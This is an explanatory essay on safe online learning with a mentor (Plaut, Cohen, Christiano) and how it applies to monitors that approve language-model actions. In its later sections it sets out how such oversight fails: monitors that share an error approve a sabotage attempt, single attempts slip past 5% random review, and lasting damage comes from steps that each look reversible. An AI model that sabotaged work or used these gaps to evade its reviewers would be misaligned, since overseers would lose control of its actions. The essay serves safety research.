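The proof constructs a hard problem. For example, suppose each case is a random point between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss decides which. The other action is riskiest in the middle of the section and harmless at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking the assumption. With L = 1, the risk of the wrong action averages 1 in 40,000.

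Over a million rounds, a learner that can ask 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess in those sections, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. The risks of catastrophe from those wrong guesses add up to about 11, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

### Asking about unfamiliar cases

The learner can succeed if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary online learner. (The formal conditions limit the class's Littlestone dimension, or limit its VC dimension and require that the cases are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how complicated the rules in a class can be.) The algorithm combines exponential weights with a test for unfamiliar cases:

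1. Exponential weights over a list of candidate rules proposes an action.
2. With a small fixed probability, the learner asks the mentor and updates the weights.
3. It also asks if the current case is too far from every stored case in which the mentor chose the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Exponential weights limits the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits the risk of each one. If the learner makes 200 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 1 in 100,000, the total risk is at most 0.2%. Plaut and colleagues choose the distance threshold and the question rate based on T, so that the total regret and the share of rounds with a question both approach zero as T grows.

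These quantities approach zero very slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a case. If it takes n numbers, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of rounds with a question is of order T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | Regret over a million rounds | Rounds with a question | Rounds needed for a regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 10⁶ |
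| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10⁴² |

A useful description of a language model's actions probably has far more than ten dimensions. The theorem proves that safe learning is possible in principle, but developers can't rely on these rates.

The algorithm never uses the payoffs, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the assumption. Unlike the method with capped losses, the algorithm doesn't require anyone to estimate in advance which mistakes would be catastrophic.

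*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that also have to earn rewards. In its example, the learner's first choice leads either to high rewards forever or to low rewards forever. If regret is measured only against what others would do in the same state, a learner in the bad state has no further regret, because all its options are equally poor. The paper instead compares the learner's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. Like policy regret, this comparison counts the consequences of the learner's earlier choices.

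Under similar assumptions, average regret per round and the share of rounds with a question again approach zero. The proof shows that regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the total regret in avoiding irreversible errors. Roughly, one such error can at worst ruin every round, so a 1% chance of making one reduces expected reward by about 1% of the possible total. The total risk, not just the average risk per round, therefore has to approach zero.

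### Asking when plausible models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that doesn't need a measure of similarity. It imitates a human demonstrator in an environment that never resets. The learner keeps a list of models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. In each round, it takes the models that are still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the learner asks the demonstrator instead of acting.

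For example, suppose two models remain plausible. One assigns probability 0.9 to the demonstrator approving a command, and the other assigns 0.6. The learner approves with probability 0.6, rejects with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If the models agreed exactly, the learner would never ask.

If the true model is among the plausible ones, the lowest probability that any of them assigns is never higher than the true probability. The learner therefore never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. Using the lowest probability resembles the minimum rule for reward models.

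The learner keeps a model on its list if the model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all more probable models. If the true model's initial probability is w, it stays on the list throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, this lower bound is 99%. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking approaches zero and that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the learner.

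The bound on questions is extremely loose. For two actions and these values of w and α, it allows up to about 5 × 10¹⁸ rounds in which the learner asks with a probability of at least 0.1. In a simulation, the learner started with about half a million models and chose restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs, it asked in an average of only 487 of 32,768 rounds, and no client ever quit.

The main weakness is that the true model has to be on the initial list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is often unrealistic, and that they have no general method for estimating w, which developers need in order to choose α.

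### Who the mentor would be

These papers don't discuss monitors of language models, but we can roughly translate their setup to that case. The policy proposes an action, the learner approves or rejects it based on the monitors' verdicts, and the mentor is a reviewer who can examine the action before it happens.

A regret bound against the reviewer limits only how much worse the learner does than the reviewer. If the reviewer's decisions carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per round, the chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one is 37%, and a learner that copies the reviewer perfectly has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest avoiding high-stakes applications unless a mentor who is almost always safe is available.

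Finding such a mentor becomes harder as policies become more capable. Christiano points out in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. He thinks the judge should be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained. Assembling such a team is a large part of the oversight problem that the monitors were supposed to solve.

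The reviewer must also be available. When cases are one-dimensional, the rates in the table imply about 100,000 questions in a million rounds, or nearly 1,700 hours of work at one minute each. Christiano's essay assumes that there is no time to consult the judge while the system is operating, so developers do so only during training. They search for situations in which the system would act catastrophically and train it on those before deploying it. An exhaustive search takes exponentially long, and a second AI system searching for these situations may miss some. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a similar case, in which a detector can be used in training but takes too many resources to run on every later output, and tries to estimate how often the trained model would still behave catastrophically.

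### Whether the learner would ask

The distance test must detect when a new case is unlike earlier ones. Two commands may differ by only one word even though one deletes temporary files and the other deletes the only backup. If the learner measures distance by wording, it may take approval of the first command as evidence that the second is safe. The 2025 sequel gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm should be far apart in a good description. The algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest relevant case, but that distance must be exact, and the sequel calls perfect detection of unfamiliar cases a major open problem.

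The guarantee can hold even if the policy adapts. In one version of the theorem, an opponent can choose each case in response to everything that has happened so far, but can't change how the learner measures distance. If the learner measured distances between the policy's activations, training the policy might change those distances, as training changed the activations that the probe read in the coding experiments of Wong and colleagues. Computing distances with a separate, frozen model would avoid this problem, but the policy could still find harmful actions that the model places close to approved ones.

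A learner that asks for help only when its models disagree can miss errors they all share, as can label-saving methods that rarely check unanimous verdicts. If four monitors each assign a 0.99 probability that a sabotage attempt deserves approval, the learner approves it with probability 0.99 and never asks for help. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the true model is among the learner's models, because it would then disagree with the others. That assumption fails for a pool of monitors that all share an error, since none of them is the true model.

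The distance test could still catch the attempt if it were unlike anything the reviewer had approved, no matter how confidently the monitors agreed. So asking the reviewer about both unfamiliar and disputed cases is safer than asking only about disputed ones, but it requires more questions.

Random review doesn't depend on the monitors' outputs, but it is better at catching repeated mistakes than single ones. If a reviewer examines a random 5% of actions, a single sabotage attempt has a 95% chance of escaping review. If the policy makes repeated attempts, an average of 19 get through before the reviewer sees one. Developers can tolerate that many failures while they collect labels if each failure is a bad summary, but not if each one is a deleted backup.

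Developers can require review of every action known to be irreversible, even if the monitors approve it. If 50 of 10,000 actions could delete data permanently or send money, reviewing all 50 takes a tenth of the work of reviewing a 5% random sample, which would contain 500 actions. The rule covers only the actions that developers have identified as irreversible, and a policy could still do lasting damage through a series of steps that each look reversible.
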